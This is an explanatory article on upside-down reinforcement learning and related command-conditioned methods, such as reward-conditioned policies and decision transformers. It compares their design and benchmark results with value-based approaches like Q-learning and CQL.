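# Upside-down reinforcement learning and command-conditioned policies: how agents are trained and steered by the return they are asked for

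## Background: how reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes actions in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's workspace, and receives numbers that score the results. Most methods train the agent to maximize the total of those numbers. Upside-down reinforcement learning, a method from 2019, instead gives the agent the desired total as an input and trains it by supervised learning, the technique behind most image classifiers. This change is appealing because the usual approach has difficulties, starting with the fact that the learner receives different information than it would in supervised learning.

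### The vocabulary in one small example

*Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy environment with four situations, or *states*: s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. In s₀ the agent chooses between two *actions*. Action a₁ leads to s₁ and yields a *reward* of 2. Action a₂ yields a reward of 1 and leads to s₂, where the run ends. In s₁ the only action is a₃, which yields a reward of −1 and leads to s₃, where the run also ends.

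An *episode* is a complete run from a starting state to an end state, and a *trajectory* is the ordered record of every state, action and reward in it. The *return* is the total reward over an episode or a stated part of one. The *horizon* is the number of time steps the agent has to reach an outcome, and it can change which action looks better. Over one step, a₁ earns 2 and a₂ earns 1. Over the whole episode, a₁ earns 2 − 1 = 1, the same as a₂.

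A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. An agent following a good policy often gives up reward now for more later. Bista (2026) describes a drone in *Reinforcement Learning* that provides wireless coverage and is running low on battery. Hovering over a crowd earns the most reward at that moment, but flying off to recharge may earn more over the mission.

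The four-state example involves no chance. In a *stochastic environment*, the same action in the same state can have different results, so the usual aim is to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

### Correct answers and scores

In supervised learning, the learner gets pairs of inputs and correct outputs, so it is shown the right answer whenever its prediction is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) gives the example of reading printed characters, where the input is a small image and the output is one of 95 possible characters. The inputs come from a fixed probability distribution. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the correct output, and training searches for the prediction function with the smallest average loss.

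A person looking for a spot with good mobile phone reception faces a reinforcement learning problem. The person walks around and checks the signal strength, which scores the current spot but doesn't show where the best spot is, or even which way to walk. A spot is the best only in comparison with others, so the person has to visit worse spots to find out that they are worse. Srivastava and colleagues write that supervised learning provides error signals, while reinforcement learning provides only evaluation signals.

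Treating a small loss as a large reward turns a supervised problem into a reinforcement learning problem. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network to predict the reward for each label, 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and picked the label with the highest predicted reward. This classified 95.4% of the validation images correctly, against 95.1% for the same network trained with the usual supervised loss.

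Barto and Dietterich also considered converting reinforcement learning into supervised learning and concluded, "In general, there is no way to do this." Supervised learning tries to reproduce an unknown function across all its inputs, while reinforcement learning looks for the input with the highest reward. One could fit a function to the observed rewards and then search for its peak, but average accuracy would be the wrong training objective, because a function can match the rewards poorly almost everywhere and still have its peak in the right place.

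Tasks with many steps add another obstacle, which Barto and Dietterich illustrate with a learner that copies an expert driver's steering and gets 99.99% of cases right. Sooner or later it makes a mistake and the right wheels drift off the road. The expert never drove there, so the training data contain no example of how to recover, and the car may crash. Jaeger and Geiger call this the compounding error problem, and the usual remedy is to let the agent collect data from its own driving. The problem matters for any method that learns by copying recorded actions, including command-conditioned policies trained this way.

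Srivastava and colleagues quote Barto and Dietterich's 2004 remark as the challenge facing their own method. Barto and Dietterich's argument concerns an agent that must find the best action. Srivastava and colleagues changed the task to reaching a specified return, so strictly speaking they did not refute the argument.

### Value functions, bootstrapping and policy gradients

The most common substitute for correct answers is a *value function*, which estimates the expected future return from a state, written V(s), or from a state and an action, written Q(s, a). In the four-state example V(s₁) is −1, so Q(s₀, a₁) is 2 − 1 = 1. If the values are accurate, the agent can choose the action with the highest one. The direct way to learn them is to record the return that followed each action and fit a network to those returns by ordinary regression. However, Jaeger and Geiger point out that the returns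 depend on what the *behaviour policy*, the policy that produced the data, did after each action. The network therefore learns what an action is worth when the old policy makes all the later choices, but the agent needs to know what it is worth when the best policy makes them.

*Bootstrapping* gets around this by building the training target partly from the network's own estimates. In Q-learning, the best-known version, the target for Q(s, a) is

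r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The idea comes from *dynamic programming*, which computes values by linking each state's value to those of the states that follow it. The maximum stands in for the best later choice, whatever the behaviour policy actually did, so the agent can learn from old data that other policies collected. The field calls this off-policy learning. Barto and Dietterich explain why it falls short of true supervised learning even though it looks similar: no teacher supplies the targets, and the distribution of states shifts as the agent's behaviour changes.

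Training of this kind can diverge. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, describe a two-state example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997. The first state's value is estimated as w and the second's as 2w, where w is a single adjustable weight. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. Suppose training updates only the first state, which leads to the second. The target is 2γw and the current estimate is w, so each update changes w in proportion to (2γ − 1)w. If γ is greater than ½, any nonzero weight moves away from zero without limit. This divergence requires a combination that Sutton and Barto named the "deadly triad": estimates that share parameters, bootstrapping, and updates that do not match how often the agent visits each state. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explains that training can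 diverge because bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this happens in practice by training many variants of the deep Q-network, an agent that learns Q-values with a neural network, on 57 Atari games. They limited rewards and set the discount so that no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates above that limit, often above a million. But no run diverged without bound, and the inflated values typically came back down. Such episodes were much rarer with a target network, a commonly used copy of the network that computes the targets and is updated only occasionally. So value learning often works when techniques like this keep it stable.

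Even with that machinery, the maximum in the target tends to select estimates that are too high, a bias that *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still treats as a source of instability. Long tasks are also hard. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) argues that when agents learn from a fixed dataset, errors in bootstrapped targets build up over the horizon. In the paper's experiments, many existing algorithms levelled off far below the best possible performance, even with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual.

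*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. In the simplest one, REINFORCE, the agent plays an episode, and training then raises or lowers the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed. The loss for one action is −log π(a|s) multiplied by that return, where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s. Without the return, this would be the standard supervised loss for copying the action. The method's weakness is that its updates are noisy. Jaeger and Geiger describe a chess player who opens perfectly but blunders in the middle game and loses, so training makes the good opening moves less likely too. Subtracting the average return expected in a state from the return that followed the action reduces the noise. The result is an estimate of the action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is expected to do than the policy's average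 in that state.

Policy gradients also need a lot of data, because the calculation assumes that the current policy produced the episodes. The basic algorithm therefore discards its data after each round of training and collects more. Corrections allow the same data to be used for a few extra rounds, but old data can still make training collapse. *GAC* (2026) reports tests on language models in which the training data lagged behind the current policy by varying amounts. Training converged stably with no lag, but it collapsed around step 220 at a lag setting of 8 and around step 130 at a setting of 32, and did not recover in either case.

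In supervised learning, the targets stay fixed, and training can reuse the same examples any number of times. Srivastava and colleagues cite reinforcement learning's shifting targets and stale data as reasons for wanting a method that uses only supervised learning.

### Hindsight labelling before 2019

One part of such a method, *hindsight labelling*, was already decades old. A *command* is an extra input that specifies the outcome wanted from the agent, and hindsight labelling treats what a past trajectory achieved as if it had been the command. In the early work, each command was a goal state for the agent to reach. The agent's policy was *command-conditioned*, which means that it took the command as an input along with the current state.

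Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) introduced DG-learning for agents whose goal changes over time, such as a delivery robot that gets a new destination after every trip. The algorithm estimates DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps to reach goal g when starting with action a in state s. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, explains that a single step can improve the estimates for every goal at once, because a move from s to s′ provides information about reaching any destination, regardless of where the robot was heading. With this "all-goals updating", the algorithm learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed. It still bootstrapped, since the target for each goal was one step plus the smallest estimated distance from s′ to that goal.

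*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to neural networks. It gives the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm learns little more than that the shot failed, even though the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The method stores each episode twice in the agent's memory, once with the original goal and once with a goal that the episode actually reached, such as its final state, and recalculates the rewards to match. This is valid because the goal affects only which actions the agent chooses, not how the environment responds to them.

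In their simplest test, Andrychowicz and colleagues used a string of n bits. The agent flips one bit at a time and receives −1 at every step until the string matches a random target. On long strings, an agent that explores at random will practically never hit the target, so every action seems equally bad. A deep Q-network solved strings of only up to 13 bits without hindsight, but up to 50 bits with it. The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and to pick up objects and place them. The policies also worked on a physical robot.

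Hindsight experience replay still relied on value learning, perhaps even more heavily. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that relabelled data are off-policy because an agent pursuing the new goal would generally have acted differently. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore needed an off-policy learner. They used the deep Q-network for the bit-flipping task and the related method DDPG for the robot, and both bootstrap. According to *C-Learning* (2020), Q-learning does not directly solve the problem of reaching goals in stochastic environments with continuous states, and adding hindsight labels gives "at best, a mediocre solution for an unclear objective function". Results also depended on the share of relabelled goals in the training data. In one maze task, choosing that share well cut the final distance to the goal by as much as half.

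### Where researchers disagree

A relabelled trajectory already has the form of a supervised example. The input is a state and the outcome that followed, and the correct output is the action the agent took. From 2019 onwards, several groups trained policies on such examples alone, without a value function. They often used the return as the outcome, an approach called *return-conditioned supervised learning*.

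Advocates of upside-down reinforcement learning hold that commands can replace maximisation, because if an agent can produce whatever return it is asked for, one can ask for a high return. Critics reply that value learning remains necessary, partly because a high recorded return may have been luck. More recent theory treats conditioning on good outcomes as a cautious improvement step that moves the behaviour policy a short way towards actions that did well. Other researchers care most about control, and are drawn to the idea that an agent which imitates recorded behaviour under a command might be safer to steer than one trained to maximise its reward. Some of these positions are compatible. For example, a critic who thinks that commands cannot match value learning on performance could still prefer them for safety.

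## The case for commands: upside-down reinforcement learning

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving an agent commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". The agent learns from its own history which actions fit such commands, without predicting reward. Srivastava and colleagues turned the proposal into a working algorithm and tested it on simulated games and robots.

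Upside-down reinforcement learning can learn from mediocre behaviour. An episode that earned a return of 40 is a poor guide to earning 200, but it is a correct example of how to earn 40. The agent can therefore learn from every episode by supervised learning, using the return the episode earned as the command. If the agent generalises well across commands, its user can then ask for a high return.

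Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the change with darts, where a throw scores more the closer it lands to the centre. A value-based agent's network takes a possible throw as input and learns to predict its score, so the agent then has to search for the throw with the highest prediction. An upside-down agent's network takes the desired score as input and learns to output a throw directly.

### The behaviour function

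The network at the centre of the method is the *behaviour function*, written B. It takes a state s, a desired return R and a desired horizon H, and gives a probability for each action a:

B(a | s, R, H) = P(action a | state s, desired return R, desired horizon H).

In a small environment one can compute these probabilities by counting. A segment is any unbroken stretch of a trajectory. Let N(s, R, H) be the number of recorded segments that start in state s, last H steps and earn a total of R, and let N(a, s, R, H) be the number of those that begin with action a. The estimate is

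B(a | s, R, H) = N(a, s, R, H) / N(s, R, H).

The four-state environment introduced earlier allows only four different segments, so the whole behaviour function fits in four rows:

| State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

An agent in s₀ that is commanded to achieve a return of 1 should choose a₂ if its horizon is one step and a₁ if its horizon is two steps.

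Several actions can fit the same command. If a₂ earned 2 instead of 1, both actions in s₀ would deliver a return of 2 in one step. If the data then contained 60 episodes starting with a₁ and 40 starting with a₂, the behaviour function would choose a₁ with probability 0.6 and a₂ with probability 0.4. Schmidhuber gives the example of a video game in which two equally long paths lead around an obstacle. The agent may learn to go left half the time at the fork, and then to move ahead with high probability once only one fast route remains. The probabilities depend on how often the behaviour policy chose each action as well as on the environment, so two datasets from the same game can produce different behaviour functions.

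The table has no row for a return of 3 from s₀, so counting gives zero divided by zero. A neural network gives some answer to any command, because it interpolates and extrapolates from the commands in its training data. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a behaviour function stored as a table cannot generalise, and Schmidhuber writes that the proposal's success depends on deep networks' ability to generalise.

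Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classifiers. For one segment, the loss is −log B(a | s, R, H), where a is the action the agent took at the start of the segment. The REINFORCE algorithm described earlier multiplies a loss of this form by the return, whereas upside-down reinforcement learning gives the return to the network as an input. A bad episode therefore counts as much as a good one in training, but it trains the network on a different command.

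### How the agent learns, acts and explores

A fixed set of random episodes could in principle supply all the training data, but in most environments random play would take far too long to produce good episodes. Srivastava and colleagues therefore alternate between training and collecting data. They tuned the settings below for a task in which the agent lands a spacecraft.

The agent first plays 50 warm-up episodes with random actions. It stores them in a replay buffer, which keeps the 600 episodes with the highest returns so far.

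To make a training example, the algorithm picks an episode from the buffer and two times in it, t₁ and t₂. It adds up the rewards between them and labels the state at t₁ with that sum and the number of steps, t₂ − t₁. This is hindsight labelling, with a return and a horizon in place of the goal state. The correct output is the action taken at t₁. In the experiments t₂ was always the end of the episode, which excludes many possible examples but suits tasks where only the total return matters. Each round of training has 150 updates on batches of 768 examples.

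To set commands for the agent's next episodes, the algorithm takes the 100 best episodes in the buffer and uses their average length as the desired horizon. It draws the desired return at random between their mean return and one standard deviation above that mean. If it selected only three episodes, with returns of 100, 120 and 140, the mean would be 120 and the standard deviation about 16, so the desired return would fall between 120 and 136. The desired return is therefore at or above the average of the best episodes, but it doesn't have to exceed the agent's record, which is 140 in this example.

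After each step, the agent updates its command by subtracting the reward it just received from the desired return and one step from the horizon. The remaining desired return is called the *return-to-go*. In the four-state example, an agent in s₀ with the command "return 1 in two steps" chooses a₁ and receives 2. Its command becomes "return −1 in one step", and the table's last row gives a₃. Subtracting a negative reward raises the desired return, so repeated penalties could make it unachievable. During evaluation, the algorithm therefore caps the desired return at the environment's maximum. It also keeps the horizon at one step or more.

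After 20 such episodes the cycle starts again. If some of them earned higher returns than the old ones, the mean of the best returns in the buffer rises, and the next commands call for higher returns. The agent explores because its commands call for slightly more than it usually achieves.

Upside-down reinforcement learning favours high returns by discarding poor episodes from the buffer and raising the commands, not through its loss function. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the method "relies on exploration to continually discover higher return trajectories". The claim that commands replace maximisation is therefore accurate for the network's training objective but less so for the whole algorithm, which keeps selecting for return.

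This way of exploring is also the part of the method with the weakest support. An ambitious command helps only if the network responds with new and useful behaviour. Srivastava and colleagues found that poorly chosen commands could slow or stall learning. They thought their simple scheme worked because the first environments they tried had few actions and a lot of randomness, which produced new behaviour by accident. They expected other environments to need further kinds of exploration. On Swimmer, one of their robot tasks, the best setting drew commands from the single best episode in the buffer. The standard deviation of a single return is zero, so the agent was commanded only to match its best return so far. Progress presumably came from the randomness in its sampled actions.

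Schmidhuber suggested commanding higher returns, such as twice the highest return achieved so far or a known upper limit on the possible return. The further the commanded return is from past returns, the more the outcome depends on how well the agent extrapolates.

### A wider language of commands

The simplest command specifies a return and a horizon. In Schmidhuber's version, the agent may have one long lifetime instead of separate episodes, and its rewards can be lists of numbers, with entries for pain, energy and time. A robot with a low battery could receive a command for little pain and little time, and would use what it had learned about both to reach the charging station without hitting anything.

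A command can also set a minimum. A segment that earned 80 satisfies "earn more than 40", "earn more than 60" and "earn more than 70". Schmidhuber adds an input that is 1 when the command means "more than this" and 0 when it means "exactly this", and trains on the same segment with one half, three quarters or seven eighths of its reward as the command. Many more recorded segments satisfy a minimum than match an exact figure. When acting, the agent can try to beat its record by setting this input to 1 and entering the highest reward it has obtained in comparable circumstances.

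Further inputs can specify a state in which the agent should finish, as in earlier goal-reaching methods. The command might then be to earn a certain reward within a certain time and end up in a certain place. Schmidhuber allows any condition that a program can check against the recorded history, such as earning more than a given reward while visiting a particular state at least three times but not more than five. To follow that command, the agent has to remember its earlier visits, so the network needs a memory, such as the internal state of a recurrent network.

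The commands could also be videos. A robot performs a movement, a person imitates it, and the robot films the person. The robot then learns to respond to the film with its original movement. After enough such pairs, the person demonstrates a new movement and the robot tries to copy it. Schmidhuber described this procedure but didn't test it.

Hindsight labelling produces many training examples from little experience. A trial of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 pairs of start and end times, and each pair yields a command that the agent carried out. Schmidhuber concludes that a single trial can convey a lot of detailed knowledge about time and reward. But the examples overlap heavily. They contain only 1,000 actions, and relabelling them cannot show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the trial's length,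 which matters little for a slow physical robot but a lot in a fast simulation. Srivastava's team fixed the end of every segment at the end of the episode, so they used only about 1,000 of the half million pairs.

### Results on four control tasks

Srivastava and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks. Two of them offer the agent a short list of actions to choose from:

- In LunarLander the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to bring it down on a landing pad. It pays a penalty at each step that shrinks as it gets closer to a good landing position, and at the end it receives 100 for landing or −100 for crashing. A return of 100 to 140 indicates a successful landing, and nearly optimal agents exceed 200.
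- In TakeCover, which is based on the video game *Doom*, the agent sees the screen and dodges fireballs by moving left or right. Monsters appear at random and grow more numerous. The agent earns 1 for each step it survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

The other two require continuous actions, meaning forces of any size within a range:

- In Swimmer a robot with three links tries to travel as far as it can through a thick fluid in 1,000 steps.
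- In InvertedDoublePendulum the agent moves a cart to balance a pole with a joint in the middle. It earns 10 for every step that the pole stays up, minus small penalties.

The baselines were well-known methods from 2015 to 2017. On the first pair of tasks, they were the deep Q-network and A2C, a policy gradient method that also learns a value function. On the second pair, they were DDPG and two policy gradient methods, TRPO and PPO, which limit how far each update can change the policy. The team tuned every algorithm by trying between 72 and 256 randomly chosen settings, depending on the task, and then trained each one 20 times with different random seeds. Upside-down agents varied so much between runs on LunarLander that, with fewer runs, the method could have looked as good as the deep Q-network.

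Over 20 runs, the upside-down agents consistently learned to land but lagged behind both baselines. Some matched the baselines' returns, while others levelled off lower. On TakeCover, upside-down reinforcement learning clearly beat the deep Q-network and A2C, even though it had to learn from images in a random environment. It also outperformed established methods on Swimmer, but it learned slowly on InvertedDoublePendulum.

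The team suspected that LunarLander's rewards favoured the baselines by guiding the agent at every step. To test this, they withheld all rewards until the last step and then gave the agent the total. The task was unchanged, and any sequence of actions still earned the same return. This time the upside-down agents learned faster and more reliably than the baselines. A2C could still reach high returns, but only with carefully chosen settings, and its training was unstable. On a delayed-reward version of Swimmer, the upside-down agents kept much of their performance with no change to their settings.

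Delayed rewards are hard for bootstrapping methods because information about the reward has to travel backwards from the last step through many estimates. Hindsight labelling avoids this problem by attaching the final return to every action in the episode. The experiment therefore supports one of the main reasons for the approach, but it does not explain why the method sometimes did better with delayed rewards than with immediate ones. Srivastava and colleagues found that result counterintuitive and left it open. They also concluded that benchmarks can hide the strengths of a method that works differently, because researchers often design reward functions alongside existing algorithms.

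### Reward-conditioned policies

Kumar, Peng and Levine developed a closely related algorithm at the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019). They showed how a command-conditioned policy could follow from the usual aim of maximising return.

Suppose that a behaviour policy μ has produced trajectories τ with returns Z. The problem is to find a distribution of trajectories with the highest possible average return, subject to a limit on how far it may depart from the data. (The limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The solution is

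p*(τ, Z) ∝ p_μ(τ, Z) exp(Z/β),

where β is a positive number that depends on the limit. Trajectories with higher returns become more likely, and the shift is stronger when β is small. Earlier methods used this formula to give good trajectories more weight in training. Kumar and colleagues split it into two parts instead:

p*(τ | Z) ∝ p_μ(τ | Z) and p*(Z) ∝ p_μ(Z) exp(Z/β).

According to the left-hand formula, the agent should act for each requested return as in the trajectories that earned it. This is supervised learning with hindsight labels. The agent should also ask for high returns more often than they occurred in the data, according to the right-hand formula. If half the trajectories earned 0 and half earned 10, and β is 10, it should ask for 10 about 73% of the time. All the improvement comes from this choice of command. The derivation gives a reason to ask for more than the average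 past return, but in this form it covers only returns that appear in the data.

The practical algorithm draws its commands from a normal distribution whose mean and width depend mostly on the highest values observed so far. One version, RCP-R, conditions on the return. The other, RCP-A, conditions on the advantage, so the network learns which actions turned out better or worse than expected by a given amount. RCP-A therefore needs a value function to estimate the expected return, and Kumar and colleagues trained one by bootstrapping.

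They ran both versions five times on each of four benchmark tasks. RCP-A did much better than RCP-R on all of them. It also beat TRPO and matched or beat PPO. On LunarLander it reached an average return of 238, compared with about 150 for upside-down reinforcement learning, a figure they took from the first report on that method. They attributed the difference to simple but important design decisions. But one of those decisions was to bring back a learned value function, so the result is better evidence for combining commands with value estimates than for using commands alone.

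The same pattern appeared when the agents learned from a fixed dataset of a million steps collected by a half-trained policy. RCP-A did better than that policy. RCP-R did about as well as behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions without any command.

Srivastava and colleagues saw a flaw in RCP-R that might explain some of its weakness. In training, the label at each step is the reward still to come, which usually shrinks towards the end of an episode. When RCP-R acts, it keeps one command for the whole episode. If an agent earns 1 per step for 100 steps, states near the end have small labels such as 5 in the training data, but the acting agent reaches them with a command of 100, a combination it has never seen. An upside-down agent would have counted its command down to about 5 by then. RCP-R's results are therefore not a fair test of commanding returns in general.

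Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that their approach fell short of the best value-based methods, such as soft actor-critic, in both final performance and data efficiency. Soft actor-critic was not among the baselines in the upside-down experiments. They also expected exploration to be a major difficulty, since the agent finds better trajectories only through generalisation and chance: "Sometimes the reward-conditioned policies might generalize successfully, and sometimes they might not."

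### Later versions of the method

In *All You Need Is Supervised Learning*, Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues (2022) observed that changing the command turns the algorithm into other known methods. Without the horizon it becomes a reward-conditioned policy, and with an empty command it becomes behavioural cloning. They trained one network design with the same settings on five versions of CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. In one version the agent learned by interacting with the environment. In another it imitated five perfect episodes, and in a third it learned from the 1,000 worst episodes of an earlier agent, which had an average return of 162. The other two versions changed the target position or the physics from episode to episode. The agent learned in all five, although Arulkumaran and colleagues accept that specialised algorithms may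 do better on each. CartPole is too easy to show whether the approach would work on hard tasks.

Other supervised learning methods can replace the neural network as the behaviour function. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control*, Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues (2024) compared a network with five such methods. Several of these use decision trees, which make it easier to see which inputs influenced an action. In CartPole, a random forest relied most on how fast the pole was turning. The network and one of the tree methods both averaged over 199 out of a possible 200 on that task.

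On LunarLander all six methods failed, with average returns ranging from −55 for the random forest to −157 for the network. Each had trained for only 500 episodes, though Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues say that is enough for most popular deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Srivastava's agents, which did learn to land, trained for 10 million steps. Reusing old data does not by itself make upside-down reinforcement learning data-efficient.

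In *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues, 2025), a generator network takes a desired return as its command and outputs all the weights of a policy network, which then plays the episode. The algorithm then stores these weights with the return the policy actually earned, and trains the generator to reproduce them when given that return. Di Ventura and colleagues compared this method with an earlier generator that also needs a network to estimate returns. On Hopper, the hardest of their three tasks, the simpler method matched the earlier one, with an average return of 2,070. It did slightly worse on Swimmer, with 300 against 320, and learned more slowly on a pole-balancing task.

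Supervised training can go wrong in this design because two very different networks can earn the same return. A generator trained to match both will produce something close to the average of their weights, which may perform badly. The problem seldom arose in the experiments, possibly because the generator settled on one way of arranging the weights early in training.

By 2026 conditioning on reward had become textbook material, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls it a widely used strategy.

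### What the authors claimed, and what chance does to the claim

The advocates' strongest claims are about what the method does not need. It has no bootstrapped targets, so it avoids the deadly triad. It needs no corrections for old data, because an old episode remains a correct example of what it achieved. It also needs no discount factor, which in Schmidhuber's view distorts the real rewards. Srivastava and colleagues called its performance "surprisingly competitive", a fair description of their mixed results. They also noted that the method introduces problems of its own, because the network must generalise from past commands to new ones and retain earlier skills as its data change.

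Schmidhuber went further and wrote that the method's potential drawbacks were essentially those of ordinary gradient-based learning, such as overfitting. This claim is easiest to defend in a deterministic environment, where an action sequence that once earned a certain return from a given state will earn it again, which is why the four-state table is reliable. In a stochastic environment, the same count shows only how often an action came before a return, not how often the action leads to that return, so a rare lucky outcome can make a bad action look like the right response to a command for a high return. The derivation of reward-conditioned policies has the same gap, because its last step assumes that the environment's transitions do not depend on the return in the command, but lucky transitions are more common than usual among episodes with very high returns.

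Schmidhuber recognised the difficulty and treated stochastic environments separately. One suggestion was to command expected rewards instead of the rewards actually received, which brings back central parts of dynamic programming. Another was to give the network the exact time of each step, so that it could connect a reward with when it occurred and would not be "misled by a few lucky past experiences". The network must then learn when the time matters, because always relying on it would prevent the network from applying past experience to new moments, and always ignoring it would let the lucky experiences mislead it again.

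Srivastava and colleagues intended the method to cover stochastic environments, and their success on TakeCover shows that it can work despite randomness, although they acknowledged that the game's random monsters made it hard for an agent to hit a precise return. But TakeCover is one game, and neither of the 2019 reports on upside-down reinforcement learning establishes when a high command will lead to good decisions and when it will lead to risky choices that succeed only by luck. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists this reliance on luck among the main limitations that later researchers identified, along with the strong assumptions such methods need to recover the best policy.

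## The case for sequence models: decision transformers and simpler networks

Upside-down reinforcement learning relies on exploration to find better episodes. In 2021 researchers turned to *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. This is hard for value-based methods because if a network overestimates an action that rarely occurs in the data, the agent will prefer that action, and no new experience will correct the error. The leading value-based method at the time was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains, lowers the estimated values of actions outside the dataset.

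Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *Decision Transformer* that a command-conditioned policy needs no such safeguard, because it never searches for the action with the highest estimate. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the actions in recorded trajectories much as a language model predicts words.

### A trajectory written as tokens

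A language model splits text into units called tokens and predicts each one from those before it. The decision transformer uses three tokens per time step: the return-to-go, the state and the action. In the four-state environment from earlier, suppose the agent takes a₁ and receives 2, then takes a₃ and receives −1. The trajectory becomes

1, s₀, a₁, −1, s₁, a₃.

The 1 at the start is the return of the whole episode, and the −1 is the return that remains after the agent has received 2 in reward. The sequence omits individual rewards because the action should depend on the return still wanted, not on rewards already earned.

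The network turns each token into a list of numbers and adds a code for the time step. It then applies several layers of *self-attention*, which update each token with a weighted average of information from the sequence, giving more weight to the tokens that match it best. A causal mask limits this average to the token itself and earlier ones, so the network cannot use the action it has to predict. Training compares the predicted action at each state with the recorded one. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns, but this did not improve performance.

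At run time, the user supplies a target return and the environment supplies the starting state. The network predicts an action, the agent carries it out, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. It then adds the new target and the new state to the sequence and repeats until the episode ends. The network receives only the most recent steps, 20 in most robot tasks and 30 or 50 in Atari games.

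This countdown is the same as in upside-down reinforcement learning, but without a desired horizon. Chen and colleagues say that, in practice, their method differs from the earlier ones mainly in its architecture and longer context.

### The original results

The Atari experiments used 500,000 recorded steps per game, 1% of the experience that a deep Q-network had collected while learning. The other main test used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and included tasks in which three simulated robots learn to run or hop. Each robot had one dataset from a mediocre policy, one from that policy's training history, and one from a mixture of mediocre and expert policies. A score of 0 corresponds to random play, and 100 to a professional player on Atari or an expert policy on D4RL.

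| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| D4RL, average of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that their method matched or exceeded the best value-based methods. The Atari evidence for this is thin, because it covers four games with three training runs each, and the Breakout score varied by almost 100 points between runs. The network did better on these games when it also received earlier steps. With only the current step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier steps help the network identify which of the many policies in the data it is imitating.

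The decision transformer's advantage on D4RL did not last. Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from the paper that introduced CQL. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) reran CQL on a newer version of the datasets that fixed problems in the old one. CQL averaged 80.6 on the same nine datasets, ahead of the decision transformer's 74.7.

### Stable training and distant rewards

The case for sequence models rested on more than average scores. Like upside-down reinforcement learning, the decision transformer avoids bootstrapping and discounting, and it can also use software already refined for language models. Chen and colleagues also expected transformers to be good at *credit assignment* (working out which earlier actions led to a reward) because self-attention can connect distant steps directly.

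To test this, they withheld all rewards until the end of the episode on Hopper, a robot that moves on one leg. With the mixed expert data, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the decision transformer's barely changed, from 107.6 to 107.3. They also used a small grid world in which the agent must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door in the third. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, against 13.3% for CQL.

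But *filtered cloning*, which discards poor trajectories and copies the rest without any command, succeeded 95.1% of the time on the same task. It also still performed well on Hopper. The decision transformer's advantage over CQL therefore seems to come from training on the final outcome of each trajectory, as filtered cloning also does. These experiments do not show that self-attention was necessary.

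### A small network often does as well

Emmons and colleagues investigated which components mattered. Their network had just two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Its only inputs were the current state and a command, which was either a goal state or the average reward per step over the rest of the episode.

On twelve D4RL running and hopping datasets (the nine above plus three from random policies), the reward-conditioned version averaged 54.7, the decision transformer 57.0, and CQL 63.0. On these tasks, the transformer did only slightly better than the simple network, and CQL, which learns values, did better than both. On the random data alone, CQL averaged 10.1 and the two command-conditioned methods each averaged just under 4.

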